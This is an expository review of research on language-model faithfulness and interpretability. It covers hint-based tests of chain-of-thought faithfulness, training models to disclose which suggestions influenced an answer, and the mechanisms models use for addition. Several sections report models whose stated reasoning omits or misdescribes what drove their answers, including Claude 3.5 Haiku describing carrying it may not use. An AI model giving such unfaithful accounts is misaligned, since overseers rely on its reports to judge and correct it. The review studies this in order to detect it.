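Among correct answers, reasoning that people judged faithful averaged 0.230 on this measure, while reasoning they judged to be an after-the-fact justification averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a justification built around a particular answer is tied more closely to it. The human labels might be wrong, since readers cannot observe what the model used either. But the same reversal appeared in a test with hints, where the labels came from an intervention instead of human judgment.

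### How strong is the alteration?

An answer may also stay the same because the altered step did not matter. If a model reasons that bacon is a meat, changing "meat" to "vegetable" greatly changes the meaning but need not affect the answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) proposes rating each alteration from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 means the alteration does not interfere with the reasoning, as with a paraphrase, and a rating of 3 means it clearly shifts support to another available answer.

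Gemini 3 Flash rated the alterations. On 96 altered pieces of reasoning, its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of a human annotator. A standard measure of how much two texts differ in meaning had almost no correlation with the human ratings, because it did not factor in the question.

The researchers then rated alterations from an earlier study by Tutek and colleagues, which had changed one step at a time and kept the others. In every dataset, more than half of the alterations were weak (rated 0 or 1). For most models, fewer than 10% were strong. A low flip rate over the whole collection would therefore be weak evidence of whether the models used their reasoning.

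Le and colleagues instead compute a flip rate $FR(s)$, the share of answers that change under alterations of strength $s$. They summarise a model's behaviour as $FR(3) - FR(0)$, with the flip rate at zero strength as the null baseline. On one set of science questions, strong alterations to the reasoning changed 29% of Llama 3 8B's answers, and strong alterations to the question itself changed 84%. These rates were 24.7 and 68.5 percentage points above their respective baselines.

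This doesn't necessarily mean the model mostly ignored its reasoning. Altering the question removes the original version, but altering a reasoning step leaves the original question and other steps in place, and these may still point to the original answer. Le and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only under the same type of alteration. Their estimates for strong changes to the reasoning also rest on few examples, and the rater sometimes mistook a 2 for a 3.

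### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Even if a hint changed the answer, an explanation that leaves it out may still describe other things the model used, so *incomplete* is a better word for it than *false*. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also classifies the failure to mention a hint as incompleteness.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this distinction on three models with three to eight billion parameters. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers were unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The changed answers had depended on the written reasoning even though it did not mention the hint.

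They also divided the hint's effect into two parts. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that followed. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then for each question

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. With the professor's hint, the average indirect effect was significant for every model and task, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

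This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it was an honest account of how the model reached it. The model could have invented the argument to justify the hinted answer, C, and the argument would still make C more probable when pasted into a prompt without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models mention the hint more often when they get more attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled explanations mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is

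$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 16 attempts, this measure reached nearly 0.9 for Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations of each question would reach about the same value. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but that is little help to someone who reads only one explanation. For hints in the prompt's metadata, more attempts barely raised the value in the small models.

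The model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. The results of the tests on the reasoning held when the researchers kept only explanations with none of the hint's words, but the 80% figure is uncertain.

If a model's explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, a reader can't learn from it whether that opinion swayed the model, even if every stated reason contributed to the answer.

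### Training models to report influence

Asking for an explicit statement removes some of this ambiguity. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, told models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". If a suggestion changed the answer, "none" is wrong, not just incomplete.

To find out which suggestions mattered, they asked each model the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the suggested answer in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model did not adopt it or gave the suggested answer in at least three of those runs. They left out cases where the model adopted the suggestion and gave the suggested answer in exactly two of those runs.

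In one test, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*. Qwen3-8B answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without the suggestion but "J.R. Ewing" with it, so the suggestion influenced its answer.

Zhou and colleagues collected a model's own responses, kept the reasoning and the answer, and replaced the final statement with one that matched the measured influence. They then fine-tuned the model on these corrected responses, which covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers.

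They scored the statements by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it doesn't. A model that always answers "none" scores 0.50. On the main test questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. As a control, they trained the same model on statements shuffled among the examples. It learned the format but scored only 0.50, so the improvement depended on training with the correct statement for each example.

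Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning did not carry over to its final statements. The model scored 0.74 when the researchers judged its reasoning but 0.50 when they judged its final statement.

The next table gives results on 1,708 questions with user suggestions and includes five of the eleven untrained frontier models. The researchers measured influence separately for each model.

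| Model | Influential suggestions credited (%) | Non-influential suggestions credited (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56 | 19 | 0.69 |
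| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74 | 12 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, untrained | 22 | 15 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained | 75 | 15 | 0.80 |

All eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. They adopted wrong suggestions less often than the small models did, so their low scores reflect poor disclosure rather than how easily a user could mislead them.

The trained models' scores are less impressive when compared with a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. This rule scored 0.76 to 0.89 across models and question sets without using the model's statement. But when the answer matches the suggestion, the rule can't tell a user whether the model would have given that answer anyway. Training produced a smaller improvement in those cases, but one the rule can't account for. Balanced accuracy on the 1,708 questions rose from 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, from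 0.61 to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.55 to 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

The models may have learned which questions they tend to get wrong, rather than how to detect influence in a particular run. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87, so the statements contained further information. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models have introspective access to their processing.

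The models' learning was also partly specific to the type of information. When Qwen3-8B trained on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on all four types raised tool-output accuracy to 0.84 but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which the training did not include.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels. The trained Qwen3-8B failed to credit 46% of influential information when one of the four other runs had given the same answer, compared with 29% when none had. In the first group, the model might sometimes have given that answer anyway, so "none" would have been correct for that run.

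Most false credits involve information the model did not need. When the trained model was asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, it answered 32 in all four runs without a suggestion. When a user suggested 32, it gave the same answer but added that it would not have done so without the suggestion. Annotators examined 50 false credits and found that 48 involved unneeded information. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend also running the model again without each piece of information, which is how they obtained their labels.

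## Combining results into a claim about what a model knows

If repeated runs confirm a model's report that a suggestion influenced its answer, they show what that one answer to one question relied on. Saying that the model knows something means predicting how it will answer many other questions, most of which nobody has asked it.

If a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it should answer correctly however the question is worded, including when a tourist asks which city to book a hotel in to be near the tower. Its answer should change when the relevant facts change, so it should answer "Rome" when asked about the Colosseum, or about a novel in which Italy moves the tower to Rome. Irrelevant details, such as the name of the person asking, should not affect the answer. Finally, the model should get the answer by using information about the tower. Researchers can test this by overwriting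 the activations that seem to carry that information.

A model that answered "Paris" to every question about a landmark's location would get the Eiffel Tower right however the question was worded, but would get the Colosseum wrong. A model that repeated the last city in the prompt might do well on reading comprehension questions until somebody added an irrelevant sentence about Madrid.

The condition about internal use is the most open to dispute, since we credit people with knowledge without examining their brains. The argument for it is that different computations can produce the same correct answers to one set of questions but different answers to other questions.

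Models meet all these conditions only to some degree, so a useful claim about knowledge gives a range of questions and an error rate.

### What each method contributes

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Claim it supports | Commonest way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input edits with a null baseline | Does the output change when one part of the prompt changes? | Prompts and outputs, ideally with probabilities | The output relies on that part, relative to the chosen replacement | The edit changes more than the intended factor |
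| Matched test items | Does a factor affect accuracy? | Prompts and outputs | The factor affects performance on items of this kind | The two halves differ in difficulty |
| Input attribution | How much did each word contribute? | Gradients, or many runs | Certain words are worth editing | The scores do not show what removing a word would do |
| Probes | Can a classifier read a fact from the activations? | Activations and labelled examples | The information is present | The model may not use it |
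| Ablation and patching | Does changing a component change the output? | Ability to overwrite activations | The component affects the output under the tested conditions | Other components compensate, or the edited state is abnormal |
| Filtered-corpus training | Would a model trained without certain text behave differently? | Training data and the means to retrain | The behaviour depends on that text | The filter misses copies, or two training runs differ by chance |
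| Influence functions | Which training examples affected the output? | Weights, gradients and training data | Certain examples are worth removing before retraining | Scores reflect the size of a gradient instead of the content |
| The model's own account | What does the model report using? | Prompts and outputs | A hypothesis to test | The account is plausible but leaves out what mattered |

Input edits and matched items test the conditions about wording, relevant changes and irrelevant changes. Patching and ablation test whether the model uses the information internally. The two training-data methods address the separate question of where an ability came from, which can affect how we interpret a right answer, such as a birthplace guessed from an Italian surname.

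### When agreement counts

Two results that support the same claim should make us more confident in it, but how much more depends on whether they could both be wrong for the same reason. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds. If $H$ is the claim and $E$ is a result, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

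The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose we want to know whether a model calculates small sums or recalls memorised answers, and we start with even odds. We change the numbers in some word problems, and accuracy stays about the same. If this result is four times as likely for a model that calculates as for one that recalls, the odds that the model calculates rise to 4 to 1. We then patch in the activation for one number from a different sum, and the answer changes to the correct new total. If that is three times as likely for a model that calculates, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

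Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two tests are independent once we know whether the claim is true. But perhaps both used sums so common that the model could have memorised them all. The ratio of 4 already allows for the chance that the model passed the first test from memory. If it did, it would probably pass the second test the same way. The correct second ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } H)},$$

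and it equals 1 if a model that recalled its way through the first test is just as likely to pass the second as one that calculates. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Most real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

These ratios are invented, but planted cues can be used to estimate real ones. If a method flags a cue in 80% of the models trained to use it and 20% of those that were not, a positive result has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, so it divides the odds by 4. If a weaker method flags the cue in 30% and 20% of these models respectively, a negative result has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, which barely changes the odds, so failing to find reliance is often only weak evidence that there is none.

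Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods could fail for different reasons. The SHAP and integrated-gradients rankings in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study do not meet this condition, because both explained the same probe. Patching and filtered-corpus training have less in common, but studies using them could still rely on the same badly chosen test questions.

### When methods disagree

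When two results conflict, researchers should check whether both measure the same thing before deciding that one is wrong. In the film review with two redundant cues, occlusion gave each cue a score of 0 and Shapley values gave each a score of 1/2, and both calculations were correct. A probe may also find the city in layer 5 while an ablation there has no effect, because the information is present but isn't necessary for the model's output.

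Some apparent conflicts between results disappear when the claim is narrower. Tighidet and colleagues found lower accuracy on invented documents, but few of the errors were real-world answers. These results conflict only if relying on memory has to mean copying from it.

If the question really is the same, one of the instruments may be faulty. The best check is a positive control, a case where the researcher already knows that the effect exists. This is how Reblitz-Richardson discovered that the overlap test had failed at one position in OLMo-3, just before the model's reply. The cause was that the activations there varied in too few directions. A measure of their effective number of dimensions is

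$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each independent direction. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the result is 10. It was 14.7 just before the reply, compared with more than 40 within the text of the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction overlaps with a set of three directions by about $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$. The directions known to be related to the set overlapped with it by about as much, so the test could not distinguish them from chance.

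Reblitz-Richardson argues that another measurement, the angle between two directions, still worked at that position. A measurement that is useless for one question can therefore be sound for another, even on the same activations. If two measurements pass their positive controls and still disagree about the same quantity, the claim probably needs revising.

### How language models add

Addition is a useful test case because several research groups have studied what happens inside models as they add numbers. A model could memorise sums, follow a general procedure or combine many rules of thumb.

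In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude that models use rules of thumb to do arithmetic. They gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other problems. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers worked out the answer. A circuit made of these components retained 96% of the full model's performance. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

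They then examined individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for these later layers to produce the right answers. Many fit a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as whether it was even. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. Each rule makes the right answer slightly more probable, and the researchers call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

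Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the model's answers in the way their labels suggest. The labels are less certain, because the researchers defined the rules after looking at the neurons' patterns and acknowledge that human assumptions may have influenced the categories.

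The model's errors did not come from a shortage of rules, since the problems it got wrong had more associated rule neurons, on average, than the problems it got right. However, the rule neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's logit on the problems it got wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They found that the activation for a number $a$ closely fits a combination of

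$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each $T$ works like a dial that completes a turn every $T$ numbers, and together with the straight line for $a$ the dials form a kind of helix. A model could add two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial for 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180° and represents 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial for 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95 itself. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial but 36° apart on the dial for 10, so using both would make the answer less sensitive to small errors.

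The researchers tested whether GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, uses this representation. They replaced its activation for one number in a sum with the fitted helix for another number and measured how much the logit of the new total rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation for the new number and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

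"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers across its layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate how the model combines the two helices. They suspect it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. We have good evidence for the helices before and after the addition, but the claim that the model combines them using trigonometry is still a hypothesis.

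Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. An attribution graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the answer and the other working out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding numbers.

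The evidence that the model uses two paths is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model might have carried in the part the method missed. Mueller and colleagues found no convincing evidence of carrying in other models, but this adds only a little support for the claim that this model doesn't carry.

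### Whether the three accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain their different conclusions. Much of the difference is in what they describe. For a neuron that responds to even numbers, Nikankin and colleagues describe the rule it follows, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its input as a periodic feature that repeats every two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to 4,587 GPT-J neurons as combinations of periodic features, and these modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them part of a more complex mechanism.

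The approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resembles neurons that respond to a range of results, and the last-digit path resembles the dial for 10. But the resemblance is loose and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, so this adds less support than repeating either experiment would.

The accounts conflict about whether models use a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they do not, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text. The evidence fits a compromise in which models represent numbers as helices and combine them using a collection of partial rules. Such rules could perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that their algorithm may be one of several that a model uses together, and the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than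 in the other two models.

Researchers could also test the accounts by predicting which sums a model will get wrong. GPT-J fails on almost a fifth of sums of two numbers below 100, so there are plenty of errors to predict. If the model adds by rotating dials, its wrong answers should reflect imprecise angles. If it combines partial rules, its errors should cluster where particular neurons do not respond as their rules predict.

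*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) makes this kind of prediction for models that write answers from left to right and so must choose the first digit before working out any carries. It proposes that they look only one digit ahead. A model following this rule would start its answer to 147 + 256 with 3, because the middle digits add up to 9, which is too small to carry into the hundreds. But 7 + 6 carries 1 into the middle column, raising it to 10, so the correct total is 403. The four models tested made errors where the rule predicts them.

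Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2's weights in a way that damaged arithmetic but spared logical reasoning. This result does little to decide between the two accounts, because a bag of rules and a precise set of dials could both depend on narrowly used directions.

Whether these models know how to add depends on the range of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. The answers change with the numbers, and patching shows that the models use internal representations of those numbers. The condition about wording is less well supported, because all three models did significantly better when the prompt included instructions. Claude's mistaken account of its method doesn't count against its ability to add, since someone can know how to do something without being able to explain it.

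### A survey of published claims

The title *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* is stronger than the paper's evidence, and such overstatement seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims from 50 papers about how models work internally. They placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and recorded a gap when the wording was on a higher rung than the method. For example, they recorded a gap when a paper used a probe to conclude that a model "encodes" a concept, or called the components found by patching "the circuit".

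They found a gap in 53.5% of claims, with a confidence interval of 44% to 63%. In 12.4% of claims, the gap was two rungs. Gaps were more common in papers that searched for circuits than in applied papers, and abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

These figures come largely from language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings with human oversight, and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. The share of claims rated as having gaps ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 41.9%, lower than in the original ratings. All seven put a claim's wording on the same rung in about a third of cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, which is below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as substantial agreement.

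The rate also depends on the rating rules, which put a claim that a component "may encode" something on the same rung as a claim that it does. The rate fell to 47.0% when the researchers excused gaps that rested only on the word "the" or on conventional verbs. The instructions placed "encodes" on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The survey is reasonable evidence that strong wording is widespread, but the exact rate depends on what readers think these verbs mean. Joshi and colleagues stress that the survey does not show that the underlying findings are wrong.

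### Networks of predicted relations

Researchers need more than careful wording to settle what a word like "reasoning" means when they apply it to a model. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to particular tasks. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this approach for tests of people in 1955 and called such a set of relations a *nomological network*.

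To measure reasoning, researchers would first write down the network. Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The theory predicts that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, and that emotional intelligence is largely unrelated to reasoning.

Researchers would then build a test for each task. The test items should represent the task and be absent from the models' training data. The scores should agree with those from another test of the same task and predict success in any practical use they stand in for. A weighted average of the task scores gives a score for reasoning. Finally, the researchers would test the prediction that, across many models, this score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

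If the predictions fail, either the tests or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben recommends doubting the tests first, because methods for designing AI benchmarks are still immature. But he accepts that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Researchers would then have to revise the theory and, with it, what they mean by reasoning.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds a rival view, that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the differences in scores. This is close to requiring that a model use the relevant information internally. Freiesleben considers it too demanding for language models, because research on their internals has so far explained only narrow behaviours, such as addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's work. Borsboom objects that correlations can never establish that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben replies that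 if an underlying cause exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least necessary.

Correlations across models can also mislead because larger models with more training do better on almost everything. Scores on tests of reasoning and emotional intelligence could rise together even if the two abilities had nothing else in common. Experiments within one model could help. If addition and subtraction use the same representation of numbers, interfering with it should affect both. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results fit this prediction. When they patched the fitted helix into subtraction problems, it had nearly as much effect as the real activation (7.05 compared with 7.45). For multiplication by 1.5, the figures were 5.16 and 7.86, so the helix seems to leave out something the model uses for that task.

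### Is it enough to predict behaviour?

A more practical view is that none of this matters if we can predict what a model will do. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success is likely to bring them closer to a real goal, and judge their methods by the results on those tasks instead of by how well the methods describe a model's internals. A shop that uses a model to add pairs of prices needs to know how often the totals are wrong, and learning about helices would not change its decision about using the model.

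Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would succeed at one but fail at the other. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. The warning is fair, but researchers can sometimes act on it by testing the model's behaviour under more varied conditions instead of looking inside it. This often takes fewer resources and requires no access to the weights.

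It is hard to know which conditions to try. Suppose the shop's model looks only one digit ahead, and the shop tests it on two-digit prices with totals below 100. The tens digit then depends only on the two columns the model uses, so the model could get every total right. Three-digit prices such as 147 and 256 would expose the problem, but the shop would have no particular reason to try them unless it suspected how the model adds.
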